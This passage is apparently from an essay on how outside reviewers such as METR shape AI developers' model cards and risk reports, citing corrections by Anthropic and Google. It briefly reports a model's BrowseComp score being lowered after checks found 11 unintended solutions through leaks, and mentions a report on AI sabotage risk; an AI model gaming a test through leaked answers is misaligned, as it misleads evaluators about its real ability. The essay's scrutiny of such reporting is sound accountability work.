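A useful attestation states what the outsider saw, which version of the model it concerns, who paid and who could change the text. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 comes close. It discloses that METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final text. It also lists questions METR did not try to answer. Anthropic's right to edit is a weakness, but readers can take it into account because it is disclosed.

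For the CB-2 conclusion, a named biologist could read the records of the long research projects and confirm how many there were, how many succeeded and whether the published example is typical. A one-page statement would be enough, and it would not help anyone make a weapon.

### Does asking work?

Developers do correct their cards, but they seldom say who prompted the changes. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a credit to the Center for AI Safety for its part in the virology test, and fixed mislabelled charts and a wrong setting for another test. The Center may have asked for the credit, but the change log doesn't record a request.

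Some corrections seem to come from a developer's own checks. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic reran those problems without the leaks, and the model still solved eight.

The expanded Gemini 2.5 Pro card is a stronger case, since Google published it after critics complained about the first one. But Google had already promised a fuller report, so the criticism may have affected only the timing, or nothing at all.

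The clearest evidence that outside reviewers can change what a developer publishes comes from risk reports rather than model cards. METR's requests led Anthropic to revise its 2025 report on sabotage. METR had advantages that ordinary readers lack, including access to drafts and an agreed role as reviewer. But when it reviewed a later report, METR named the exact error and kept its original objections public, and any reader can do the same.
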